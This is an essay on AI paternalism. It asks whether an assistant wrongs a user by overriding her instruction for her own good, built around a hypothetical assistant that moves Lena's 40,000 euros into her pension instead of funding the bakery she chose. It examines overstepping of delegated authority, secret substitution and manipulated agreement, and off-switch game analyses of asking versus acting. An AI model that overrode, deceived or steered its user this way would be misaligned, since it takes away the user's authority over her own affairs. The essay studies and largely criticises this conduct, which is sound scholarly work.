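# Whether an AI system can wrong its users by overruling them for their own good

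## How a person can be wronged by a decision that leaves them better off

Paternalism is the practice of deciding for other people, for their own good, in matters that are theirs to decide. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly debated paternalism by doctors, friends and legislatures, but the question now arises for AI assistants too, because they can act as well as answer questions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the mild example of an assistant that a user asks to buy a movie ticket. It might check the schedules and reviews, consider what she usually likes, and pay without further prompting. An assistant with that much freedom can also go against an instruction because it estimates that the user has chosen badly. Sometimes the estimate will be right, and the user will end up better off than if the assistant had obeyed. It is then not obvious what grounds she could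 have for complaint.

### Harm and wronging

Harming someone is different from wronging her, though everyday speech conflates the two. To harm someone is to lower her welfare, which means making her life go worse for her than it otherwise would have. To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to her, which gives her in particular a complaint. Either can happen without the other. Someone who opens a café may ruin the older one across the street without wronging anybody. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary wrongs her, even if her life goes exactly as it would have otherwise.

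Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes Fatima, who loves loud live music and has ignored her doctors' warning that without earplugs she may lose her hearing altogether within the year. On the night of a concert, her friend Rob hides her car keys because he is worried about her ears, and she misses the show. If Rob's worry was sound and Fatima keeps hearing she would have lost, he has not harmed her, but he has still taken control of something that belongs to her.

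Rob owes it to Fatima to leave her keys alone, and this gives her a standing that nobody else has. She can release him from the duty by lending him the keys, and if he breaks it, she can demand an explanation and an apology. Groll treats rights, authority, claims and obligations as related concepts, so if only Fatima has a right to the keys, then normally only she has authority over their use and can make demands on others about them.

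A more serious medical case reached the Ontario Court of Appeal in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Georgette Malette, 57, arrived unconscious at a hospital in Kirkland Lake after a head-on collision. A nurse found a signed card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness who refused blood under any circumstances. The doctor on duty, David Shulman, knew of the card but concluded that she needed blood to preserve her life and health, and transfused her himself. She recovered well and sued. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and from good motives, and that the treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". The judge still held him liable for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone without her consent, and awarded Malette $20,000. The appeal court upheld the award.

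The court reasoned that if the patient had not carried a card refusing blood, Shulman could lawfully have given her the same transfusion while she was unconscious, because in an emergency a doctor may assume that a person wants help. The transfusion would have benefited her just as much in that case, so the doctor's mistake was to override her refusal.

Malette's case is an imperfect example. The $20,000 compensated her for mental distress, so a skeptic can say that she was harmed. She also believed that accepting blood meant forfeiting eternal salvation, so it is hard to call her better off without judging whether that belief is true. The England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) is a clearer example with respect to damages, because the award was too small to measure a loss. Ms B was 43 and paralyzed from the neck down, and her doctors refused to switch off the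 ventilator that kept her alive. The court found that she was competent to refuse it and that the treatment was unlawful, and it awarded her £100, as The Independent's *Miss B* reported. 4PB's case summary, *Re B consent to treatment capacity*, records that the hospital had cared for her with devotion and that the damages were nominal, in recognition of the trespass. Both cases concern a patient's control over her body, however, which does not settle what an assistant owes its user when the decision is about her money.

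### Why a complaint can survive a benefit

The simplest explanation is that Rob's duty to Fatima was to leave her keys alone, not to produce the benefit, so saving her hearing does not fulfill it. Similarly, a borrower who keeps your money past the agreed date and invests it profitably for you has still not repaid you on time.

Property cannot be the whole explanation, though. Groll changes the case so that Fatima can reach the concert only in Rob's car, which she will take with or without permission, and Rob hides his own keys, touching nothing of hers. Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her if he acts only, or overridingly, for her good and without regard to whether she wants the help, because competent adults have authority over who acts for their good in that way. Gifts and surprise parties are acceptable because friends can normally assume permission. A professor may also make students hand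 in drafts they would rather not write, because enrolling in the course gives the professor some permission to act for their benefit. A user also gives an AI assistant some permission of this kind when she hands over her accounts, and the dispute will often be about how far it extends.

In *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, Bengtson and Midtgaard argue that closeness does not make paternalism less wrong. The grounds they reject for thinking otherwise include the better knowledge that intimates have of each other. If they are right, holding years of a user's records does not give an assistant permission to overrule that user.

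Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, has proposed a related right. According to LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), he holds that people control how others may use their good, much as they control how others may use their bodies and property. Van Oosterum distinguishes this account from those of Groll and David Enoch, who exclude a person's good as a motive for acting on her, while Parry excludes it as a justification. The difference matters for software because an assistant may have no motives in the relevant sense, yet the company behind it can still cite the benefit to the user as its justification.

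Whether anyone has the right that Groll describes is disputed. *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, a reply to him, argues that he has picked out the wrong one. It ties paternalism to taking over a matter within another person's legitimate agency (her capacity to form aims, decide and act) out of distrust of that agency. Groll himself claims only that paternalism towards competent adults is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a real reason against it, which stronger reasons may outweigh.

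### Lena's case

Suppose Lena, who is 58, has an AI assistant that manages her accounts. She tells it to put 40,000 euros into opening a bakery. The assistant judges this a mistake and puts the money into her pension instead. Five years later, her welfare is 75 on a 100-point scale, whereas it would have been 60 if the assistant had obeyed.

The money is Lena's, she is competent, and her instruction was clear. A different history, such as an earlier agreement about large withdrawals, might change the verdict. The assistant "judges" only in the sense that its estimates ranked the pension above the bakery and it acted on that ranking. Readers who doubt that software can owe duties can treat Lena's complaint as one against the company that built or runs it. The example uses exact numbers to stipulate that the assistant was right, though no instrument measures welfare this finely.

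The assistant overrode the user, meaning that it acted on its own view without her agreement after she had decided otherwise. The alternative was deference, which means leaving the decision to the user even when the system estimates that she is mistaken.

### What the fifteen points could consist of

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) divided theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a more expansive one. Parfit's division is enough to show how much the number 75 leaves unspecified.

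Hedonism identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that, on this measure, a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would have a better life than a fulfilled human of eighty if it lived long enough. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality. Critics reply that if one pleasure can be better than another because it is nobler, pleasantness is no longer the only thing that counts. Robert Nozick raised a stronger objection with his experience machine, which would give its user whatever experiences she most valued, such as that of writing a great novel, without her writing a word. He thought that plugging in would be a mistake. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from activities they believe matter in themselves,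 so reluctance to plug in is weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems. If hedonism is right, Lena's 75 means that her life with the pension has a better balance of pleasure over pain than the bakery would have brought.

On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The machine is no problem for these theories, since someone who wants to write a novel does not want to hallucinate having written one. It is harder to say which desires count. Counting only present desires fails because a furious adolescent whose mother has kept him from a nightclub may want, at that moment, to shoot himself. Adding up satisfied desires over a lifetime also fails. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, and few would think a life better for containing thousands of satisfied cravings. A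 more careful version counts what a person would want for her life as a whole if she knew the facts. She must still actually have the desire, because giving her something she would want only if she were better informed satisfies no desire of hers. So the assistant's defenders cannot claim that Lena gained merely because she would have chosen the pension if she were better informed. The 75 has to come from things she really wants, perhaps security or free evenings.

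According to objective list theories, the value to a person of goods such as knowledge and friendship does not consist in her enjoying or wanting them. Some philosophers follow Aristotle and explain the list by arguing that its items perfect human nature, while others rely on reflective judgment alone. Critics usually object that such theories are elitist, because they can count someone's life as improved by things she neither likes nor wants. Hybrid theories answer this objection by counting a good only if the person also enjoys or desires it. Autonomy, understood as living one's own life for oneself, can also go on the list. If it does, the override itself reduced Lena's welfare, and the figure of 75 already includes that loss, because the example stipulates that the number covers everything that belongs in her welfare.

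None of these theories settles whether the assistant was entitled to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could hold a highly elitist view of welfare and still think paternalistic interference is always wrong.

### Two ways to define paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin writes that one person acts paternalistically towards another when the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. In 1972 he had written more narrowly of "interference with a person's liberty of action". *Internal and External Paternalism* quotes that phrase and widens it to cover interference with decision-making.

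Judgment-based definitions of paternalism do not require that anyone lose a liberty. Under Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes, a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgment or agency for another's, in matters within the other's legitimate control, because she regards her own as superior. Dworkin described paternalism in similar terms in 1988.

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about Rob's own keys. Fatima had no claim to his car, so it is hard to name a liberty he took from her, and a strictly liberty-based definition implies that he did not act paternalistically. A judgment-based definition implies that he did, because whether to risk her hearing was Fatima's decision and Rob made it for her. Dworkin calls the liberty condition the trickiest of his three and offers a similar puzzle, in which a father distrusts one child's financial sense and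 leaves the money to a sibling to spend in that child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, yet the father's choice looks paternalistic.

Judgment-based definitions have a problem too, because they require an account of which decisions belong to whom. People say that Rob has substituted his judgment for Fatima's when his view prevails, but nobody says that she has substituted hers for his when her view prevails. Groll infers that the word "substitute" presupposes that the decision was Fatima's.

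For assistants, the better definition of paternalism is still substituting one's own judgment for another person's, for that person's good, in a matter that is theirs to decide. Moving Lena's 40,000 euros is paternalism under either definition, since it deprives her of the use of her money. But suppose a bank's lending assistant turned down her loan application purely for her own good. The bank's money is not hers, just as Rob's car was not Fatima's, so only the judgment-based definition clearly covers the refusal.

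Dworkin's entry also distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist permits interference only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and with knowledge of the facts. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and others may hold him back until they know he understands the danger. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he does understand it. Lena understands what she is doing, so only a hard paternalist could defend the override.

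### The welfarist challenge

Welfarism is the view that every moral reason depends on somebody's welfare. A welfarist would find no basis for Lena's complaint, because she is fifteen points better off and nobody else is worse off. Her score already includes her anger at the assistant, the bakery she never opened and whatever value lies in running her own life. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) summarizes the argument for paternalism: where it is possible to stop people from harming themselves, nothing counts against doing so. Obeying Lena would have helped no one and left her fifteen points worse off, so whoever insists on it seems to be putting a principle ahead of her welfare. Stephen Darwall proposed that to contribute to a person's welfare is to be something one ought to want for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her. If so, anyone who cared for Lena should have wanted her to have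 the 75.

The welfarist can also accept the reactions that Rob and Dr. Shulman provoke. Friends and doctors often misjudge other people's lives, so a firm rule of consent may prevent more damage than it causes. That would be reason enough for courts to enforce it and for people to feel bound by it, even in the occasional case where it does no good. But this defense of consent depends on those facts remaining true. Dworkin argued in an earlier essay, *Paternalism*, that utilitarian reasoning can establish a presumption against interference but never an absolute prohibition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that if people can distinguish the cases where interference does more good than harm, and if allowing it there creates no greater harms, then they should sometimes interfere. An assistant that accurately forecast its users' lives would give people a way to distinguish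 those cases.

Dworkin argues that benefiting people is not enough to justify an act, because any sensible view has to separate good done to people with their consent from good "thrust upon them against their will". The welfarist can fairly ask what that separation protects, if not welfare. Opponents of paternalism often reply that people have a right of autonomy whatever the consequences, but this gives the welfarist little reason to believe in such a right when respecting it would have meant fifteen fewer points for Lena. A better reply would identify something that the assistant owed Lena and did not give her, and that the fifteen points do not replace.

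There are three plausible ways the override may have wronged Lena. It may have disrespected her conception of the good, which is her own view of what is worth having, doing and being in life. It may have denied her participation, an active part in reaching the decision and carrying it out. Or it may have exposed her to a system with exclusive control over the outcome, so that her instructions took effect only when they happened to match its estimates.

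## Establishing what was disputed and who settled it

The description of Lena's case so far includes only the assistant's ranking and the transfer that followed, which is too little to test any of these explanations. To judge the case, a reader would also need to know what she and the assistant disagreed about, how the assistant acted on the disagreement, what authority she had given it, and who owed her the duty it may have breached. A different answer to any of these questions can change the verdict even if all fifteen points stay the same.

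### What the disagreement was about

When the assistant ranked the bakery as a mistake, it may have disagreed with Lena about a fact. Perhaps she believed the lease ran for ten years, when the landlord could end it after one. They may have disagreed about means, if both aimed at a steady income for her at 67 but differed over whether a bakery would produce it. They may have agreed on every probability but differed over how much risk to accept. Or they may have disagreed about ends, if Lena wanted to run a bakery whatever it did for her income, while the assistant's ranking put security first.

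It is easy to mistake a disagreement about risk for one about facts. Suppose Lena has another 60,000 euros in savings. She and the assistant both expect the pension to turn her 40,000 into 52,000, and both think the bakery is equally likely to be worth 120,000 or nothing. Her total wealth would average 120,000 with the bakery, compared with 112,000 with the pension, so someone who cares only about the average would pick the bakery. But for someone who thinks halving her wealth is as bad as doubling it is good, the gamble is worth only about 104,000 (the square root of 180,000 times 60,000), so she would pick the pension. More evidence about bakeries would not settle this disagreement. The assistant's caution comes from its design or training, and Lena need not share it.

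A person's own preferences can conflict too. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into immediate wants, instrumental goals, identity and values. Lena might be tired of her job this week but have thought of herself as a baker since she was twenty. A provider could defend the override by claiming the assistant served her deeper preference for security. But Kanwal and Tran also list achievement among widely shared values, and if Lena holds both, choosing which should prevail is a decision about ends.

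Asking Lena may not reveal a preference she already had. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favor a medical treatment when they read its survival rate rather than its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. Lena's original instruction is therefore better evidence of what she wanted than any answers she gave after a series of questions about poverty in old age.

Wording can also hide what kind of disagreement is taking place. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) presents DAWN, a system that acts on what it infers about a user's motivations, and concedes that AI outputs often mask subjective judgments by sounding authoritative. "The bakery is a poor investment" sounds like a finding about the bakery, but it may depend on an assumption about what Lena wants money for.

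The kind of disagreement matters because correcting a user's factual error takes no authority away from her. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, contrasts authority over what is true with authority over what people do. An expert's word gives you a reason to believe something only to the extent that it is likely to be right, so it makes no sense to say that you know a claim is false but believe it on the expert's authority. But you can sensibly say that obeying a demand will do no good and that you still have a reason to obey it.

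Lena has no authority over how long the lease runs, but she does have authority over her 40,000 euros, and being wrong about the lease does not transfer that authority to the assistant. Her error is a reason to tell her about the lease and let her decide again. If the assistant instead decides that her money should go toward a secure retirement, it is choosing her goal for her rather than correcting her error. Someone who thinks some goals are objectively better than others may reply that Lena can be wrong about her goals too. That would be a reason to argue with her, but her authority over the money does not depend on her being right.

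A useful test is whether Lena would have given the same instruction if she had known everything the assistant knew. If she would have changed it, telling her would have been enough. If not, the dispute was about risk or goals, and the assistant had nothing to correct.

### What the assistant did

The assistant had many options besides moving the money into the pension. The table orders responses from those that leave the decision with Lena to those that take it from her.

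| Response | In Lena's case | Does the decision stay with her? |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | It compares the two investments and recommends the pension | Yes |
| Warning | It tells her that the landlord can end the lease after a year | Yes |
| Request for confirmation | It asks whether she still wants to go ahead | Yes |
| Open refusal | It declines to make the transfer and tells her so | Usually, if she can pay another way |
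| Delay | It holds the payment back for a time | Only if the opportunity outlasts the delay |
| Open substitution | It pays into the pension and tells her | No |
| Secret substitution | It pays into the pension and lets her think the bakery payment is on its way | No |
| Manipulated agreement | It steers her into asking for the pension herself | Only in appearance |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, codes for replies that leave decisions with the user. An assistant might ask the user what matters most to her, tell her that the choice is hers, or decline to decide. Such replies are weak evidence that the user decided, because an assistant can give them and then pay the money into the pension anyway. Asking Lena to confirm once lets her catch a slip, but asking a tenth time with no new information is an attempt to wear her down. An assistant can also settle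 the matter without refusing, for example by holding the payment until Monday when the seller of the premises will wait only until Friday.

It is less clear whether refusing to help counts as deciding for someone. If Lena can log in to her bank and make the transfer herself, an open refusal means she spends ten minutes doing so. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should be fiduciaries, bound like a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first. It considers the objection that such an agent would refuse a user's request for tips on the best vape because vaping is unhealthy. It replies that a fiduciary should advise users and respect their autonomy, not act as a moral authority. But even if the agent refused, the user could still decide whether to vape, since the tips are easy to find elsewhere.

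The availability of alternatives does not excuse every refusal, though. Groll imagines Eleanor, the owner of a large company, who is considering banning trans fats in its cafeteria solely for her employees' good. She surveys them and imposes the ban even though they unanimously oppose it. They could bring their own lunch, yet Groll expects many people to find her decision unjustified. He would not object if she had done it to save money or because her conscience forbade her to contribute to unhealthy eating. On one account he considers, a patient may have no right to demand an operation but can still demand that the doctor not refuse it solely for the patient's own good. Shiffrin also allows that people can act paternalistically while staying within their rights.

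So an assistant's refusal can be paternalistic even when it leaves the decision with Lena. If she has no practical way to pay except through the assistant, for example because it opened the account and she has no login, the refusal also makes the decision for her.

Open substitution at least lets Lena object while she may still be able to reverse the payment. Secret substitution removes that chance, and it can happen before she has formed any wish. In another of Groll's cases, Sabina secretly pays down the debts of her friend Ernest. She is not acting against his will, because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, but he would be very upset to find out. Groll counts her conduct as paternalistic. Similarly, an assistant that quietly moved Lena's spare cash into her pension before she had thought of a bakery would not have overridden any decision of hers, but it would still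 have made a decision that was hers to make.

Manipulated agreement is the hardest response to detect because Lena gives the instruction herself. *Internal and External Paternalism* explicitly counts manipulation and deliberate misinformation as paternalism, but an assistant can manipulate without saying anything false. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes "stealth influence", in which a system exerts pressure under the guise of care or expertise, through framing, sequence, warmth and gentle repetition. Lena's assistant might show her only the local bakeries that failed and bring up the pension every evening until she asks for it. She might be satisfied afterwards even if she was manipulated, so her satisfaction cannot rule it out. *Situating Vulnerability* instead examines how the decision formed, including whether the user had real alternatives and whether her reasons were her own.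 The boundary is hard to draw because any presentation of two options frames them somehow, but hiding the successful bakeries is clearly manipulation.

### What authority Lena had given

Paying into the pension was a substitution only if Lena had not authorized it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the term "mandate" for the record of what an agent may do for its principal, the person it acts for. The mandate sets goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal creates it by her own act and can revoke it. Delegation can fail early, when her wishes are translated into a mandate, because the agent may misunderstand what she meant. If Lena told the assistant to look after her money, she may have meant that it should pay her bills on time, but the software may have stored the goal of maximizing her wealth at retirement.

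*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes stricter terms. Authorization should be explicit, granular and specific to a task, and high-risk actions should require additional confirmation. By that standard, permission to pay Lena's bills would not cover pension contributions, and moving 40,000 euros would need separate approval.

Delegation can also come with conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegations that apply only in stated circumstances, that agents can pass on to other agents only a fixed number of times, or that need several people's approval. Lena could have allowed pension contributions of up to 500 euros a month. If the money came from a joint account that also required her husband's approval, the decision was not hers alone, and the assistant could properly have waited for him to agree.

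A broad mandate is harder to judge. Suppose Lena had told the assistant three years earlier to invest her savings however it estimated would be best for her retirement. That instruction alone would cover the pension payment. But the bakery instruction was later and more specific, and it came from the only person entitled to change the mandate, so the assistant no longer had discretion over the 40,000 euros. *Delegation Rights* requires that revocation stop pending automated actions as well as cancel the agent's credentials, and warns that without effective revocation, delegation would begin to resemble handing over the account. The case would be more complicated if Lena had asked the assistant in advance to overrule her, but a general instruction to invest well is not such a request.

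A user's past reliance on an assistant does not give it the authority to overrule them either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) distinguishes appropriate reliance on an assistant from the authority that users grant it. Lena may have accepted every suggestion for three years because they were good, and she remained free to reject the next one. The paper adds that a user who has the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not necessarily control the resulting action. For example, Lena might approve a document called "savings plan" without learning which account it would fund.

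The provider could argue that anyone who installs a financial assistant implicitly authorizes it to protect her. Groll defends gifts and surprise parties by appealing to implied permission, and he anticipates the complaint that this explanation is too convenient. He answers that whether permission is implied depends on the details of the relationship and of any past consent. In Lena's case, those details include an express instruction to the contrary, which leaves little room for implied permission.

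### Obeying for the wrong reason

An assistant can fail to respect a user's authority even while doing exactly what she asked. Groll shows this with two patients who each need an operation to insert a feeding tube. Bob, who has had a stroke, understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk. Carl is somewhat confused about where he is, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor and has never been competent to make such decisions, but he insists that he does not want surgery. Suppose neither man gets the tube, and in both cases the person responsible explains that the patient did not want it.

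The two explanations sound alike but rest on different reasoning. Carl's surrogate, who decides on his behalf, considers only what is good for Carl. His resistance matters because surgery against his will could traumatize him, and perhaps because shaping his own life is part of his good. In this case his resistance outweighs everything else, which makes his will what Groll calls "substantially decisive". Bob's will is "structurally decisive". His refusal is like an order that only he can give, and it makes what would be good for him irrelevant to whether the doctor may operate. She can still try to change his mind. But if she tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it, he can fairly object that it was never her decision.

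In a variant of Lena's case, the assistant obeys. It still forecasts 60 points for the bakery, but predicts that an override would distress her so badly that the pension would bring only 55, so it pays for the bakery. Lena gets what she asked for because she asked, but the assistant treats her instruction only as evidence about her welfare. Had it predicted milder distress, it would have put the money into the pension. Her will is substantially but not structurally decisive, so on Groll's definition the assistant acts paternalistically even though it obeys her. A welfarist will not object, but Lena cannot make plans around an instruction that takes effect only if the assistant predicts that ignoring it would upset her enough.

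Groll does not think that weighing someone's wishes in this way is always wrong. Another employer, Zella, bans trans fats because her employees petition for the ban and persuade her that it would be good for them. Groll finds her decision acceptable. She is guided by their good rather than their authority, but unlike Eleanor, she does not think their judgment is deficient. In 2012 Groll favored explaining the wrong by that difference in attitude. By 2018 criticisms of such explanations had more or less convinced him, and he turned to the right described earlier, which concerns who may act for a person's good. His distinction between the two roles a person's will can play does not depend on which explanation is correct.

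Critch and Krueger (2020) used a medical analogy for a similar purpose in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, an agenda for research on extinction risks from AI. Allan is bedridden but alert, and his doctor, Betty, is confident that he should have an anesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to refuse, but the law requires his consent, so she must accept his answer rather than slip the drug in among his other medications. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems to defer in this way on certain decisions, even when a system appears to understand better than people do what they will later prefer. On that view, the prospect that Lena would be grateful in five years was not enough to justify the override.

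The analogy is less demanding than Groll's distinction. It specifies how Betty should behave but not why, so she would satisfy it even if she complied only because a quarrel would deprive Allan of more sleep than the drug would give him. It also relies on a legal duty without explaining why Allan should have that protection. Critch and Krueger wanted deference partly so that people could keep correcting AI systems, and they warned that too much deference could be catastrophic, for example if a system running a city's electrical grid obeyed one person's order to shut it down. But obeying that order would endanger other people, whereas the bakery mostly puts Lena's own money at risk.

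### Who owed her the duty

If Lena was wronged, someone must have owed her what Jonker calls a "directed" duty (*In Defense of Directed Duties*, 2017). That could be the assistant, the developer that built it, or the deployer (the company that offers it to her).

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If so, the assistant could not break a duty to Lena, just as a faulty cash machine could not. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that earlier arguments of this type rely on an outdated picture of AI and neglect machine learning, citing AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo is good evidence that programmers need not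 write every rule a system follows, but playing Go well does not show that a system can recognize a duty to anyone.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks which obligations it would be useful to assign to an AI, regardless of the AI's nature. It argues that when an AI can cause significant harm, society will need ways to hold either the AI or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. Holding the AI itself accountable is most useful when nobody can find its operator. Lena's assistant has an identifiable provider with assets, so holding the software accountable would be less useful. Lawmakers may also rule it out. According to an opinion piece in Undark (2026), US states are writing legislation to prohibit AI personhood.

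Blaming the assistant can also let people escape responsibility. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes him as saying that the gap arises because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) warns of an "ethics sink", where people fail to notice such a gap because they mistakenly treat the system as a moral agent. If the provider tells Lena that the assistant made an error of judgment and has since been updated, she may never learn who approved its access to her savings.

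Participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still tended to hold developers causally responsible when an AI played a leading causal part. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to apportion fault, first with the AI system as one of the parties and then without it. In a scenario about a leaked manuscript, one participant assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same participant assigned 12 percent to the victim, 47 to the deployer and 41 to the user, so two of the AI's 15 points went to the victim and six to the user. Lena is both victim and user, so the same pattern would leave her with more than half of the AI's share.

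These findings about how people assign blame do not establish who owed Lena anything. The better answer is usually that a company wrongs the user through the system. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the worry that the norms built into an AI could give some people illegitimate authority over others or let them coerce others. They consider the coercion objection more promising, but say its proponents still have to show that an AI's norms can coerce users. Lena's case avoids that difficulty because the assistant moved her money rather than merely declining to help.

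Which company is answerable, and for what, depends on where the override came from. If the developer set a rule that protects retirement savings from risky withdrawals, its staff decided in advance for every customer in Lena's position. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recognizes that designing systems to promote human flourishing adds moral and legal responsibility, but it leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing. If a deployer that sells pensions tilted the ranking to earn fees, Lena's complaint is about disloyalty rather than paternalism, because the deployer wasn't acting for her good. If the behavior emerged in training without anyone choosing it, the company may still have failed in a duty to check that software with access to her accounts would follow her instructions.

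*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out a framework for delegating tasks to AI agents and people that includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. If software cannot bear responsibility, a company that delegates a decision to it remains responsible. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that this is not enough when someone's fundamental interests are at stake, especially life or liberty. It holds that a moral agent must own such decisions, and that leaving them to a non-human entity would be an injustice even if human experts agreed with the result. A 40,000-euro investment probably falls short of that threshold, but deciding whether to switch off Ms B's ventilator would meet it.

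## Testing the claim that the user is better off

Lena's scores of 75 and 60 are stipulated. A real assistant has only a forecast when it moves the money, and anyone who judges the case five years later can see how her life went with the pension but not how it would have gone with the bakery. An override based on a bad forecast makes her worse off, so even a welfarist has reasons to leave the decision with her. Those reasons weaken as forecasts improve, and may eventually disappear.

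### Mill's argument from self-knowledge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that even the most ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or misapplied to individual cases. He concluded that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place. Mill also valued individuality for its own sake, but this argument is only about who is likely to be right.

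Mill was thinking of neighbors and legislators, who had not read years of a person's bank statements, messages and calendar entries. Lena's assistant may have a better record of her spending than she can remember, and it need not treat her as a typical 58-year-old. But the records cover her life so far, and opening a bakery would be a departure from it. If she has never run a business, they contain no direct evidence of how she would cope with starting work at four in the morning. The assistant has to estimate that from people who resemble her, which is still a general presumption, though a more detailed one. She may also know things the records leave out, such as her sister's offer to help.

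*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a person and an assistant each know something the other does not. In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code scores 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. New code on the old version crashes the computer and scores −5, while old code on the new version fails harmlessly and scores −1.

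If the assistant always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code. So even a perfectly rational user can gain from an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

But if the assistant could tell her which code it has, she would approve only the matches and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. That supports telling Lena what the assistant knows, but it would equally support letting the assistant decide if she could tell it everything she knows. Mill's argument therefore survives only for knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, and it would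 weaken further if assistants became better at drawing that knowledge out.

### How much a good track record proves

On the view Lange (2025) defends in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lena should treat a reliable assistant's output as a contributory reason, which she adds to her own reasons for a belief instead of replacing them. The argument for replacing them is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgment only lowers your accuracy. Lange rejects this argument. An AI's statistical success can lead people to assume that it has already considered everything they know, and if they discard their own reasons for an unexplained output, they have nothing left to check it against.

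Lena's disagreement lowers the chance that the assistant is right. Suppose the assistant picks the better of two investments 90 percent of the time, Lena does so 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 decisions they would disagree on 34, and the assistant would be right in 27 of those. Its chance of being right when she disagrees is therefore 79 percent, not 90. If Lena were as accurate as the assistant, the chance would be 50 percent. Overrides happen only when the two disagree, so a provider that cites the assistant's overall accuracy exaggerates how often its overrides succeed.

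Lange lists four grounds for withholding or revisiting reliance on an AI: the question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the AI, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons the AI plausibly did not consider. The first and last could both apply to Lena. A good record of forecasting pension income does not validate a forecast of whether she would enjoy running a shop, and her sister's offer may be missing from the assistant's data.

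However, Lange thinks people should by default rely on a recognized AI authority when none of these grounds applies, although he thinks few current systems would qualify. His argument is also about what to believe, so on Groll's distinction it does not affect Lena's authority over her money.

### When asking is worth more than acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to calculate the value of asking a user. It models a robot that is designed to maximize a person's utility but has incomplete information about what that utility is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

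Let U be the change in Lena's welfare if the assistant pays into the pension instead of obeying her and paying for the bakery. U may be negative. Overriding her without asking is worth E[U], the probability-weighted average of U. Obeying her without proposing the pension is worth 0. The assistant can also show her the pension proposal and follow her answer. If she approves it exactly when it would benefit her, she gets U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)].

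Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as high as the value of either alternative. It is higher than both if U could be either positive or negative, even when the assistant is highly confident that the override would help.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. In the last row of the table, the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether U is positive or negative.

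| Response | If U is +10 | If U is −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override without asking | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a user who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask a user who errs at rate e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 8 − 12e |

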